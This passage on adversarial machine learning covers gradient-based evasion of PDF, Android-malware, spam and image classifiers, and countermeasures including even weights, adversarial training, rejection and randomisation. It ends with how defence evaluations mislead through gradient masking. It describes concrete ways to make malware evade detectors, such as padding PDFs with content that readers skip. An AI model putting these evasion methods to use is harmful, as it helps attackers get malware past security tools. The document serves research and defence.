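A step in the opposite direction takes the file to (4.68, 1.20), where the score is 0.15. The gradient there is (−0.460, −0.389), and the next step takes the file to (5.60, 1.98). That point is 2.32 from the start, so the attacker moves the file straight back toward the start, to (5.31, 1.85). The score is now −0.34, and the SVM accepts the file.

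Another file, B, starts at (2.5, 1), on the other side of the malicious support vector. The steepest way down from there leads away from both support vectors.

| Attack | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no density term | (3.5, 1), score 0.94 | (4.68, 1.20), score 0.15 | (5.31, 1.85), score −0.34 |
| B, no density term | (2.5, 1), score 0.98 | (1.30, 1.03), score 0.34 | (0.50, 1.05), score 0.14 |
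| B, with density term | (2.5, 1), score 0.98 | (3.15, 2.01), score 0.58 | (3.79, 2.53), score −0.10 |

Without the density term, the SVM never accepts B, because its score would approach 0.1 however far the attacker moved it. The last row adds a density term with λ = 5 and k((x − xᵢ)/h) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/10), using the legitimate support vector as the only legitimate sample. After one step, B's score is higher than it was without the term, because B has to pass the malicious support vector on its way. After two steps, the SVM accepts B.

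### Adding keywords to PDF files

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurs in a file, whereas Šrndić and Laskov used different features. An attacker can easily add objects and their keywords by appending a new version to the file, but removing an object may corrupt the file. The simulated attacker could therefore only increase the counts. The distance d was the number of keywords she added, and d_max ranged from 0 to 50.

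The data consisted of 500 malicious files from a public collection called Contagio and 500 legitimate files from the web. The team randomly split the files into equal training and test sets five times and averaged the results. They attacked linear SVMs, SVMs with an RBF kernel and neural networks with one hidden layer, varying the settings of each. They set each classifier's threshold to block 0.5% of legitimate files, then measured how many malicious files got through. Each test set held only about 250 legitimate files, so 0.5% was about one file, and the threshold depended heavily on which files were in the set.

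With perfect knowledge and no density term, the attack evaded the linear SVM almost every time after adding only 5 to 10 keywords, mostly by adding /Linearized repeatedly. The RBF SVMs were somewhat harder to evade, but they also failed as the attacker added more keywords. This contradicted the idea that a nonlinear transformation is enough to protect a classifier.

The neural networks seemed much more robust because the attack's search failed. Biggio and colleagues found that for most malicious files, the attack had stopped after a few steps because the score was nearly flat. The SVM had withstood the copied legitimate file for a similar reason.

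When the team added the density term, with λ = 500, many more files evaded the neural networks. The attack also became significantly more successful against an RBF SVM with γ = 1. It became less successful against linear SVMs, because following the classifier's gradient alone had already worked and the density term used up some of the permitted changes.

### Attacking through a surrogate

The team then repeated the experiment with an attacker who knew only the features and the type of classifier. She trained her surrogate on 100 files labeled by the target, a fifth as many as the target was trained on. Without the density term, her attacks succeeded only slightly less often than those of an attacker with perfect knowledge. The results were similar when she used the files' true labels, so she could have trained the surrogate without querying the target.

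This is good evidence that hiding a classifier's parameters isn't enough to protect it, though the conditions favoured the attacker. The team drew the attacker's 100 files from the test set, so they came from the same sources as the target's training data. A real attacker might have to use files from elsewhere. The surrogate was also the same type of classifier as the target, so the experiment didn't show whether an attack could transfer between types, for example from an SVM to a decision tree.

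The experiment also used keyword counts, and the paper doesn't report building and opening the altered files. Biggio and colleagues argue that the files would be straightforward to build. For instance, an attacker can raise the count of /Comment by inserting comments.

### A three that passes for a seven

To show what the attack does to an input, Biggio and colleagues also tried it on a handwritten digit. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel digits, so each had 784 features. They trained a classifier on 100 images to tell threes from sevens, then changed a three in steps of 10 grey levels until the classifier classified it as a seven. They allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels, equivalent to turning about 20 pixels from black to white.

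Without the density term, the classifier soon misclassified the image, though it looked only faintly like a seven. Adding the term made the score fall more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of a three and a seven.

In "Wild Patterns", Biggio and Roli describe the digit attack from the 2013 paper as the first adversarial example on MNIST "against nonlinear learning algorithms". According to the 2013 paper, however, the classifier was an SVM with a linear kernel. The attack could also have been run on a nonlinear classifier, but the paper's only evidence about nonlinear classifiers comes from the PDF experiment.

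The attack on the digit is also the paper's only image experiment, which matters for the later dispute about who discovered adversarial examples. Biggio and colleagues didn't attack photographs or large image collections, and their neural networks weren't deep, since they had only one hidden layer. They also didn't try to make the changes invisible, whereas the changes that Szegedy and colleagues used to fool deep networks were striking because people couldn't see them. A malicious PDF file has to keep working after it is changed, but it doesn't have to look the same.

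### A detector in public use

In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov used the gradient attack themselves in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*. Their target was PDFrate, an online service that scored how likely a submitted PDF file was to be malicious. PDFrate used a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each apply a series of simple tests to a file and then vote. The score was the percentage of its 1,000 trees that voted "malicious".

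Such a score has no useful gradient, since it stays constant until a change makes some tree switch its vote. So Šrndić and Laskov trained an SVM with an RBF kernel as a surrogate, ran the gradient attack against it with the density term included, and submitted the resulting files to PDFrate. Unlike the 2013 experiment, this tested whether attacks could transfer to a very different type of classifier.

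They also attacked with real files. PDFrate read a file's raw bytes from beginning to end, whereas a PDF reader starts at the end and uses an index to find the objects it needs. The attacker could therefore insert text that PDFrate counted but PDF readers skipped. This let her change 68 of PDFrate's 202 features, 35 in either direction and 33 only upwards. Adding text also changed other features, such as the positions of objects relative to the file's length, so the files only roughly matched what the attack had computed. An independent analysis service confirmed that the files were still malicious.

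Šrndić and Laskov started with 100 malicious files that PDFrate had seen in training, which should have made them harder to disguise. All but three initially scored 100%. After the gradient attack, the median score was between 29% and 34%, depending on whether the attacker had PDFrate's training data. At least three quarters of the files scored below 50%, so a user with a 50% threshold would have let them through.

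An attacker without PDFrate's training data had to collect her own files and train a surrogate SVM on them. The surrogate classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly, but the attack still reduced the median score to about a third. This partly addresses the doubt about the 2013 surrogate experiment, in which the attacker's files came from the same sources as the target's.

Copying legitimate files also worked better than in the 2013 experiment. For each malicious file, the attacker tried copying 30 different legitimate files and submitted the version that did best against her own classifier. This reduced the median score to between 28% and 42%. The features and the target also differed from those in 2013, so trying 30 files may not be the only reason for the improvement.

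The results on the surrogates are the most direct evidence on the claim about nonlinearity. The gradient attack moved all 100 files well into the region that these RBF SVMs classified as benign. Šrndić and Laskov thought the attack would very likely have evaded PDFrate completely if PDFrate had been one of these SVMs. One of the two surrogates had classified more than a quarter of the files as benign before the attack, which makes its result less impressive. But the other, trained on PDFrate's own data, had correctly classified every file as malicious.

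Biggio and Roli treat this as a refutation of the 2013 claim, and it does refute the general idea that an RBF kernel makes an SVM hard to evade. But the 2014 paper doesn't explicitly withdraw the claim. It also doesn't retest the original detector, whose 6,087 features were different, and it gives the attacker more freedom by letting her lower some features as well as raise them.

Other researchers did attack the original detector, by then called Hidost. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, obtained the trained model from Šrndić and Laskov and assumed an attacker who could see only its scores. Their program made random changes to a malicious file, checked that each new version still behaved maliciously, kept the most promising versions and changed them again. For all 500 malicious files they tried, it produced a version that evaded the detector.

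Xu and colleagues rejected the assumption that an attacker can only add content, and their program could also alter a file's existing structure. In *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb* (2013), Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto presented a related attack that hid malicious content inside a legitimate file instead of disguising a malicious one. An attacker with this much freedom could therefore easily evade the original detector. None of these experiments tested the detector against a gradient attack that could only add content, so they don't show how well it would have performed under the exact rules that Šrndić and Laskov set in 2013.

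## Choosing and testing a countermeasure

After a simulated attack exposes a weakness, the designer has to choose a repair. Most repairs make the classifier slightly worse at its ordinary task, so it makes sense to start with those that change it least. For a linear filter, this means keeping the same words and the same kind of rule but changing the weights.

### More even weights

The five-word spam filter was easy to evade because so much of the score came from one word, "prize". Learning algorithms give the largest weights to the words that best separate spam from legitimate mail in the training data, and a spammer can often guess which words those are. In *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, Kolcz and Teo (2009) proposed keeping the weights as even as possible, so that the spammer has to change more words.

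Suppose the designer gives "prize", "click" and "free" a weight of 1.5 each, instead of 3, 1 and 0.5, and changes nothing else. An email with all three words still scores 3.5. Disguising one word lowers the score to 2 and disguising a second lowers it to 0.5, so the spammer now needs three changes instead of two. The table repeats the calculation for the four spam emails used earlier.

| Words in the email | Original score | Changes needed | Score with even weights | Changes needed |
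|---|---|---|---|---|
| prize, click, free | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| prize, click | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| prize, thesis | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| click, free | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The email with "prize" and "thesis" now gets through unaltered. A legitimate email whose only listed word is "free" used to score −0.5 and reach the inbox, but it now scores 0.5 and goes to the spam folder. The score rose because the even weights treat "free", which was weak evidence of spam, as strong evidence.

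In practice, an algorithm sets the weights. In one of Kolcz and Teo's methods, the designer trains many linear classifiers, each on a random subset of the words, and averages their weights. A classifier trained without "prize" has to rely more on "click" and "free", which raises the average weights of those words. The averaged classifier is still linear, so it runs as fast as a single one.

The Cagliari team recognised this as a standard way of building an ensemble, a group of classifiers that decide together. In *Multiple classifier systems under attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) tested on spam filters whether this method evens out the weights, and whether bagging does too. Bagging gives each classifier a random resample of the training emails instead of a random set of words. An impostor can often get past a two-trait biometric system by faking one trait, which contradicts other researchers'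 argument that ensembles are secure because an attacker must fool several classifiers at once. Biggio and Roli warn that a badly combined ensemble can be less secure than a single classifier.

### Which penalty counters which attack

Most learning algorithms already use regularisation, which penalises complicated rules to stop the classifier from fitting chance patterns in the training data. For a linear classifier, this usually means penalising large weights. In *Nightmare at test time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) noted that regularisation also spreads the weight more evenly, but they thought it too generic to protect a classifier in a particular task and modelled the problem as a game instead.

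Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, found an exact connection between regularisation and protection against altered data. A linear SVM measures its error on an example x with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), where w·x is the weighted sum of the features and y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The loss is zero for an example well on the correct side of the threshold and grows linearly as the score moves in the wrong direction.

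Suppose that an opponent may shift each training example xᵢ by δᵢ, with a total budget of c for all the examples together. The designer wants the weights that do best against the most damaging shifts:

minimise, over w and b, the maximum of Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b)), subject to Σ ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c

If no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, this problem is equivalent to ordinary regularised training:

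minimise, over w and b, c‖w‖* + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

Here ‖δ‖ measures the size of a shift, and ‖w‖*, the dual norm, is the most that a shift of size 1 can move the score. The proof relies on the fact that every choice of weights leaves at least one example on the wrong side. An opponent who uses the whole budget on that example can raise its loss by c‖w‖*. Splitting the budget among several examples can't raise the total loss by more, because an example's loss never rises by more than its score moves.

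The right penalty therefore depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. The last two columns of the table show the most that a change of size 1 could move the five-word filter's score if its features could take any value.

| Measure of the attacker's changes | Matching penalty | Original weights | Even weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes (ℓ₁) | Largest weight (ℓ∞) | 3 | 1.5 |
| Straight-line distance (ℓ₂) | Straight-line length of w (ℓ₂) | 3.39 | 2.83 |
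| Largest change to any one feature (ℓ∞) | Sum of the weights, ignoring signs (ℓ₁) | 6 | 6 |

Spreading a classifier's weights evenly halves the damage an attacker can do by concentrating on a few words, but it doesn't help against an attacker who changes every feature a little, such as every pixel of an image. The standard SVM uses the ℓ₂ penalty, so it isn't the best choice against a spammer who rewrites a handful of words. Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016) report in *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* that matching the penalty to the attack, or counting one kind of training error more heavily than the other, can drastically improve a linear classifier's security.

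The theorem assumes a weaker opponent than the spammer in the Cagliari simulations. The spammer can reword every spam email, whereas the theorem's opponent has a single budget for changes across the whole training set. If each of m examples could move by c, the penalty could be as large as mc‖w‖*, which Xu, Caramanis and Mannor consider overly conservative. The designer can use the theorem to choose the kind of penalty but still has to decide how heavily to apply it.

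The result is also looser for SVMs with an RBF kernel, which can always separate their training data, so the regularised loss is only an upper limit on the worst case. The shifts it covers are in the kernel's transformed space, but under mild conditions protection there also protects against changes to the inputs.

### A test on Android malware

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) used this reasoning to harden Drebin, a malware detector that runs on Android phones. Drebin checks an app, without running it, for a long list of items, such as a request to send text messages or a call to a suspicious system function. A linear SVM then adds up the weights of the items found.

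An attacker wants to change as few items as possible, because each change might break the app. The penalty that matches this attack is therefore one on the largest weight. The team got nearly the same effect by training an SVM in the usual way but keeping every weight between a lower and an upper bound.

They used about 121,000 harmless and 5,600 malicious apps, kept the 10,000 most informative features, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless apps. Without an attack, an ensemble that combined bagging with random subsets of features did best, detecting over 96% of malware. The standard SVM and the capped SVM detected slightly less.

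When an attacker who knew all the weights changed two features, the standard SVM's detection rate fell to 60%. The capped SVM's rate fell that far only after fifteen changes. Demontis and colleagues call this an improvement of about ten times, but the ratio is 7.5. The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the standard SVM, 1 in the ensemble and 0.5 in the capped SVM, so the ensemble evened out the weights, but less than the caps did.

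Counting changes may understate the benefit of the cap. The attacks on the standard SVM mostly added features typical of harmless apps, whereas those on the capped SVM tended to remove features typical of malware. Removing features is riskier for the attacker because it may stop the app from working. The simulated attacks altered only the lists of features, so they don't show how many real apps would still work after fifteen changes.

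The team also ran the malware through DexGuard, a commercial tool that disguises an app's code, as an attacker who knew nothing about Drebin might. At the same threshold, every detector still caught at least 90% of the malware. Disguising the code this way reduced detection much less than two well-chosen changes did against the standard SVM.

Spreading the weights makes an SVM's decisions harder to explain, even when it barely reduces detection. Drebin shows users which items made an app suspicious, and this explanation is less informative when thousands of items have similar weights than when a few have large ones. The team also tried to make evasion harder by using only features that the attacker can't remove, but that detector was significantly worse at catching unaltered malware.

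### Training on simulated attacks

The designer can add simulated attacks to the training data instead of choosing a penalty. If the designer disguises "prize" in some of the training spam, for example, the algorithm learns to rely more on "click" and "free". The spammer's best attack then changes, so the designer has to simulate the new attack and retrain, perhaps many times.

Dalvi and colleagues proposed this in 2004 as a game between a spammer and a filter designer. The spammer gains something when an email gets through but loses something with each alteration, so she chooses the changes that evade the filter with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than her gain. The designer works out these changes and then chooses the filter that does best on the altered mail. In the team's spam experiments, a filter that anticipated the changes did much better than an ordinary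 one.

Biggio and Roli see little difference between this idea and adversarial training, in which the designer of a deep network trains it on adversarial examples. Researchers also write adversarial training as a two-part problem, much like the one Xu, Caramanis and Mannor studied. The inner part finds the permitted changes that most increase the training loss, and the outer part finds the parameters that keep this loss low. The inner part has a simple formula for a linear SVM, but for a deep network the designer usually has to search for the changes by following gradients, and repeat the search as the parameters change.

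In "Wild Patterns", Biggio and Roli describe retraining on attack samples as heuristic, with no formal guarantee that it will converge or make the classifier robust. More rigorous approaches use game theory to prove when the contest between designer and attacker has a stable outcome, but these proofs assume that each side knows everything about the other. Biggio and Roli object that real attackers don't follow the fixed rules of a game and may have different goals from those the game assumes. They suggest checking the assumptions against attacks that actually occur, which is another reason to combine anticipating attacks with reacting to them.

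Retraining also takes a lot of work when there are many features. The attacker can combine changes in so many ways that the designer may not be able to generate enough samples to represent them. A penalty on the weights removes the need to generate these samples, but the designer has to know which penalty corresponds to the attack.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier's decisions are largely arbitrary in regions where it had no training data. An attacker can exploit these regions, and the designer can respond by making the classifier output no decision there.

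In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (2017), Melis, Demontis and colleagues tried this with iCub, a humanoid robot that learns to recognise objects people show it. A deep network that other researchers had already trained turns each picture into 4,096 numbers, called deep features, and a simpler classifier uses them to identify the object. Retraining the whole network would take more computing power than the robot has, so the team changed only the simpler classifier.

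They used an SVM with an RBF kernel and one discriminant function per object. Each function's value falls as the input moves away from the training data. If no value is positive, the robot rejects the picture and can ask a person to label it.

The team tested the robot's vision on 28 objects and on an easier set of seven, with 100 pictures of each object. Their attack altered each picture, within a set limit, to produce the most confident wrong answer. Without rejection, the linear and RBF SVMs lost accuracy at similar rates as this limit rose. Accuracy fell more slowly with rejection in most of the tests. It even rose for small changes, apparently because the altered pictures landed in blind spots and rejecting them counted as a correct answer.

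Rejection became less useful as the permitted changes grew, because the altered pictures moved out of the blind spots and into regions among the training examples of another object. Melis and colleagues traced this to the deep network. They changed training pictures by a distance of 10, either at random or in the direction the attack chose. The random changes moved the deep features by 0.022 on average, while the attack moved them by 2.386, more than a hundred times as far.

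Changing the simpler classifier cannot solve this. If an altered picture of a detergent bottle produces the same 4,096 numbers as a picture of a cup, any rule that recognises the cup will also classify the bottle as a cup. The designer has to change the features, here by retraining the deep network so that small changes to a picture cause only small changes in its output. Demontis and colleagues found the same limit with Android malware. When they simulated an attacker who imitated harmless apps and could change many features, the lists for malicious and harmless apps became so similar that no learning algorithm could have separated them well.

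Designers can also defend against poisoning by looking for unfamiliar examples in the training data. Biggio and Roli argue that poison must differ from the other training data to have any effect. A designer can therefore remove outliers before training, or use a learning algorithm that limits the influence of any one example. These defences seem less promising against the attacker studied by Kloft and Laskov, who gradually moves a detector's centre with inputs that the detector accepts as normal.

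### Keeping the attacker guessing

All these defences are meant to work even if the attacker knows about them, but the designer can also try to hide information from her. Biggio, Fumera and Roli proposed choosing the classifier at random from a set, so that the attacker can't know exactly where the boundary lies (*Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, 2008).

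They illustrate the benefit with a version of Dalvi's game. An attacker gains 5 if her input gets through and nothing if it doesn't. The system uses filter 1 or filter 2, each with probability one half. A small change to the input lowers her payoff by 3 and gets past filter 1 only, while a larger one lowers it by 6 and gets past both.

| What she does | Result if she knows it is filter 1 | Result if she knows it is filter 2 | Expected result if she doesn't know |
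|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small change | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Larger change | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If the attacker knows she faces filter 1, she makes the small change and gets through. If she doesn't know, her best choice is to leave the input unchanged, and the system catches it even when filter 1 is in use. Uncertainty can also lead her to make a change that fails.

The benefit of randomising depends on how much each change reduces the spammer's result. If the small change subtracted only 1, her expected result would be 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5, so she would make it and get through half the time. A spammer who can send another copy for almost nothing has little reason to be deterred by those odds. Randomising too much also does harm, because the set of filters will then include some that classify ordinary mail badly.

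To test the idea, Biggio and colleagues used SpamAssassin, a spam filter that adds up the scores of 619 rules. They trained SVMs on different random samples of 1,000 emails to obtain 100 sets of weights, any of which the filter might use. They assumed that the attacker knew all 100 sets but not which one the filter was using. However, they found it infeasible to devise real modifications to the emails. The team later said that this work had given no clear-cut conclusions because Dalvi's model makes unrealistic assumptions.

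A decade after the proposal, *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (2018) still described most existing work as using deterministic models. Biggio and Roli considered it an open question how much randomisation hinders an attacker who is training a surrogate model.

### Balancing accuracy against security

Making a classifier reject more inputs, or drawing its boundaries more tightly around the training data, usually makes it reject more legitimate inputs too. Melis and colleagues tested a stricter threshold on the vision system of the iCub robot, letting each object's discriminant function miss an additional 5% of genuine examples. The system became significantly more secure but misclassified more unaltered pictures.

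Demontis and colleagues put the trade-off into a formula and used it to choose the caps on their weights:

r = A + λS

The designer picks the settings with the highest r = A + λS, where A is the detection rate without an attack, S is the average detection rate as the attacker changes more and more features, and λ is the weight given to S. For example, if one detector has A = 0.96 and S = 0.3, and another has A = 0.94 and S = 0.7, the first has the higher r when λ = 0.01 (0.963 versus 0.947), but the second does when λ = 0.1 (1.01 versus 0.99).

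The team set λ to 0.01. Since S can't exceed 1, the chosen setting could lose at most one percentage point of ordinary detection on the tuning data, compared with the other settings they tried. They still gained a good deal of security, probably because many sets of weights detect unaltered malware about equally well. A designer who expects frequent attacks could choose a larger λ.

### Attacking the repaired classifier

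To measure S fairly, the designer has to simulate a new attack on each version of the classifier. Samples crafted against the old version may fail against the new one only because the new one has different weaknesses. Demontis and colleagues did this by giving the capped weights to the simulated attacker, who then removed features instead of adding them.

The iCub test was less demanding. The attack maximised the difference between the wrong object's score and the right one's, with no term for the rejection threshold. An attacker can increase this difference while both scores are negative, and the robot then rejects the picture. An attacker who knew the rejection rule would also try to make the wrong object's score positive. She could add the density term from the 2013 attack on PDF detectors, which moves a sample towards the training data of the class she wants to imitate. Rejection might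 well help less against her, particularly for the small changes where it looked most effective.

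## Recognising a security evaluation that misleads

Unrealistic assumptions about the attacker can make a classifier look less secure than it is, as happened when silicone fingerprints were assumed to be perfect fakes. Mistakes in running the attack, such as a bug in the code or too few steps, nearly always make a classifier look more secure, because an attack that fails through a mistake looks just like one that fails against a good defence. This may have happened with the iCub robot's rejection rule.

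This has happened many times with deep networks. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) report in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that later work soon disproved most papers proposing a defence, and they largely blame the difficulty of evaluating defences. A designer who has worked hard on a defence must then try as hard as possible to break it, and can easily stop too soon.

### What a failed attack proves

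Biggio and Roli call the result of a perfect-knowledge attack an empirical upper bound on the damage. But the attack the designer runs is only one of those the attacker could choose, so

damage found ≤ greatest possible damage

The experiment shows that an attack can do at least the measured damage, but this is the maximum only if the optimiser has found the best attack. The designer can be sure of that with the linear spam filter, but not with a neural network, where gradient descent may get stuck. The claim that a nonlinear PDF detector was almost impossible to evade was based on a weak attack.

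Carlini and colleagues say that an attack gives an upper bound on robustness, or equivalently a lower bound on damage. Biggio said the same in his 2025 keynote, and added that a failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists.

A lower bound on robustness requires a proof that no permitted change to a given input can cause an error. Suppose a classifier labels 100 unaltered images correctly. The designer proves that 30 of them are safe and finds successful attacks on 45 others, so the status of the remaining 25 is unknown. The classifier's accuracy on these images under the best possible attack is then between 30% and 55%. A designer who ran only the attack would report 55%.

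Proofs of robustness also have limits. In 2019, verifying even a modest network often took too much computation, and the best defences without proofs often seemed far more robust than defences with proofs. A proof also covers only the inputs the designer applied it to, not those the classifier will receive in use.

Attacks are still much more informative than random tests because they search for failures directly. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

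### A defence that hid its gradient

In 2016, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation. The designer trains one network as usual, then trains a second on the probabilities the first assigns to each class, instead of on the plain labels. The second network seemed to resist attack very well. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) repeated the original evaluation on 100 images, and the network still classified 95% of them correctly.

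The cause is an extreme form of the flatness that stopped the gradient attack on the neural networks in the 2013 PDF experiment. The network's last step turns the class scores into probabilities. With two classes, the slope of a probability p with respect to the difference between the scores is again p(1 − p). This slope is about 0.00005 if the difference is 10, and about 10⁻⁸⁷ if the difference is 200, which ordinary single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Distillation produces very large differences, so an attack that follows the gradient of the probabilities has no direction to move in and stays where it started.

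The network may be just as easy to fool as before. If small changes to the pixels can shift the scores by hundreds, there is an adversarial example nearby that the usual search method has failed to find. Researchers call this gradient masking.

The attacker can avoid this problem by following the gradient of the scores, which doesn't vanish when the probabilities reach 0 or 1. When Pintor and colleagues made this change, accuracy fell from 95% to 1%. They also tried a ready-made automatic attack, which left accuracy at 99% when it used the probabilities and at 0% when it used the scores.

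Distillation had failed long before this. Papernot and colleagues themselves evaded it using a surrogate with a smoother decision function, as Šrndić and Laskov had done against PDFrate. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then broke distillation directly and also bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

Some of those detectors failed even against an attacker who didn't know they were there. Carlini and Wagner included this test only to show how weak the detectors were, but later researchers cited it as a reason to test new defences against attackers who were also unaware of them. Carlini and Wagner now regret not making their purpose clear.

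### Seven defences out of nine

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for the same problem in the defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Nine of the 13 defence papers claimed to withstand a perfect-knowledge attacker without offering a proof, and seven of those nine relied on hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely, reducing accuracy to about 0%, and one partially. Their attacks stayed within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

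They distinguished three ways in which a defence can spoil the gradient. One is to include a component with no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Changing a pixel from 100 to 101 has no effect, so the gradient is zero. Over larger changes, though, the rounded value rises as fast as the original. The attacker can therefore run the real rounding step when she classifies the image but, when computing the gradient, pretend that rounding left the pixels unchanged. This trick is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

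A defence can also make random choices each time it classifies an input, such as shifting or rotating the image. Each gradient reflects one random choice, and following it may not help with the next. The remedy, called expectation over transformation (EoT), is to average the gradient over many random choices at every step. An attacker facing the randomly chosen spam filters that Biggio, Fumera and Roli proposed in 2008 could similarly average the weights of all the filters.

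Finally, the gradient can become extremely small or large. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) traces this to defences that feed the output of one network evaluation into the next, many times over. If each pass halves the gradient, 100 passes shrink it to about 10⁻³⁰ of its original size. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying attacks through a surrogate against any defence with hidden gradients, because a surrogate without the defence still has usable gradients.

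### How to tell that an attack isn't working

Many of the checks in Carlini and colleagues' guide follow from the principle that giving the attacker more freedom or knowledge can't make her best attack worse. If a stronger attack does less damage than a weaker one, something is wrong with the stronger one. For example, an attack's success rate should never fall as the permitted change grows, and an attack that takes many steps should beat one that takes a single step. Attacks that use gradients should also beat those that use only the classifier's outputs. If they don't, the defence is probably masking its gradients.

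Some results are impossible for any classifier. An attacker with no limit on her changes can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so an unlimited attack should always succeed. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and she may change each by up to 0.5, she can turn every image into the same plain grey. No classifier can then do better than guessing, so if an experiment shows otherwise, the attack has failed.

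The designer can check whether the attack has had enough steps by doubling the number and seeing whether the attack succeeds more often. On common image collections, 100 or 1,000 steps are usually enough, but in one case researchers needed a million. Limiting the steps does little to make the attacker more realistic, since hardly any attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

Running several attacks helps only if they differ and the designer combines the results correctly. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on images 1 to 50 out of 100, and another on images 41 to 90. Accuracy is 50% under each attack, but an attacker can use whichever works on a given image, which reduces accuracy to 10%. The designer should therefore take the worst result for each image before averaging. Testing a classifier only with the attack used to train it is also risky, because the classifier may have learned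 to resist only that attack.

None of this replaces an attack designed for the particular defence, which Carlini and colleagues consider the most important part of an evaluation. The attacker should know how the defence works, and the designer should ask what might defeat it and try that. Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mechanically, since a useless defence could pass every check and some of the strongest defences known in 2019 didn't pass them all.

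### Automatic warnings

Other researchers later found that 13 defences published after the guide were again less robust than claimed. Pintor and colleagues, mostly from the Cagliari group but including Carlini, therefore wrote software that checks for signs of trouble while an attack runs.

| What goes wrong | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing or zero | Computing it returns zero or an error | Approximate the component responsible, as in BPDA |
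| The gradient is too noisy to follow | The attacker's objective differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the input | Average over many random points or choices, as in EoT |
| The code throws away a success | The final sample fails, but an earlier one succeeded | Return the best sample found |
| The attack stops too early | At least 1% of its total progress came in the last ten steps | Take more or larger steps |
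| The attack ignores part of the defence | The sample fools the surrogate but not the target | Attack the complete defence |
| The attack gets stuck | It fails even with no limit on the changes | Change what the attack optimises |

The discarded successes were a new discovery. An attack can produce a sample that the classifier gets wrong, then alter it further so that the classifier gets it right again by the last step. Standard code for one of the most common attacks returned only the final sample, even if an earlier one had worked. The four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks, including Foolbox and CleverHans, all had this fault.

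Pintor and colleagues then repeated the evaluations of seven defences and fixed the attacks. The table gives the share of images classified correctly under attack.

| Defence | Original attack | Repaired attack | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Gradient of zero |
| A network that keeps only its strongest internal signals | 67% | 9% | Noisy gradient, discarded successes, too few steps |
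| Random changes to the image | 32% | 0% | Noisy gradient, discarded successes, too few steps |
| An ensemble of varied networks | 48% | 0% | Only ten steps |
| A detector of adversarial examples | 77% | 1% | Too few steps, and a gradient too small to follow |
| JPEG compression before classification | 74% | 1% | Attack ignored the compression |
| Rejection of unfamiliar inputs | 75% | 3% | Too few steps, and the attack got stuck in the rejection class |

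Like the iCub system, the last defence used SVMs with an RBF kernel to reject inputs unlike the training data. An attack that took the rejection class into account reduced its accuracy to 3%. This adds to the doubts about the iCub result, though the two systems were not identical. Members of the group that had developed the evaluation procedure proposed this defence, but evidently tested it with a weak attack. One of them, Angelo Sotgiu of Cagliari, also co-authored the paper that broke it.

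These results don't show how often published evaluations are wrong, because Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defences that others had already broken. They used only 100 images per defence, but an error of a few percentage points wouldn't change the overall result. They also tested a network hardened by adversarial training, which triggered no warnings and kept an accuracy of 48%, so the software doesn't flag every defence.

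Pintor and colleagues then tested six more recent defences with two automatic attacks. All six triggered the last warning in the list, because some attacks failed even with no limit on the changes. They call these evaluations unreliable, which is fair, but they didn't repair the attacks to see how far accuracy would fall. A warning means that the attack is faulty, so the defence might still be as good as its designers claim. A defence that triggers no warnings may still be insecure.

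### The smallest change or the most confident error

Even a well-run attack can answer the wrong question, and Biggio and Roli think that much research on deep networks made this mistake. It relied on minimum-distance attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here f(x) is the class the classifier assigns to x. Biggio and Roli accept these attacks for studying how sensitive a classifier is to small changes, which was the original purpose of adversarial examples in deep learning. For security evaluation, they prefer maximum-confidence attacks like the one on the PDF detectors, because an attacker has no reason to stop when the classifier is only barely wrong.

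They also argue that a designer who runs maximum-confidence attacks with increasing budgets gets a complete security evaluation curve. The designer can then say that accuracy drops by no more than a certain amount if the change is no larger than ε. They say minimum-distance attacks support only a statement about the average change.

This part of the argument doesn't hold if the designer keeps the individual distances. Suppose that two classifiers get the same five images right, and that the smallest changes that fool them are:

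- classifier A: 1, 2, 2, 4 and 11
- classifier B: 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5

The average is 4 for both. But an attack with budget ε can succeed on an image exactly when the smallest change that fools the classifier is no larger than ε. The designer can therefore find the accuracy at any budget by counting the images that need a larger change.

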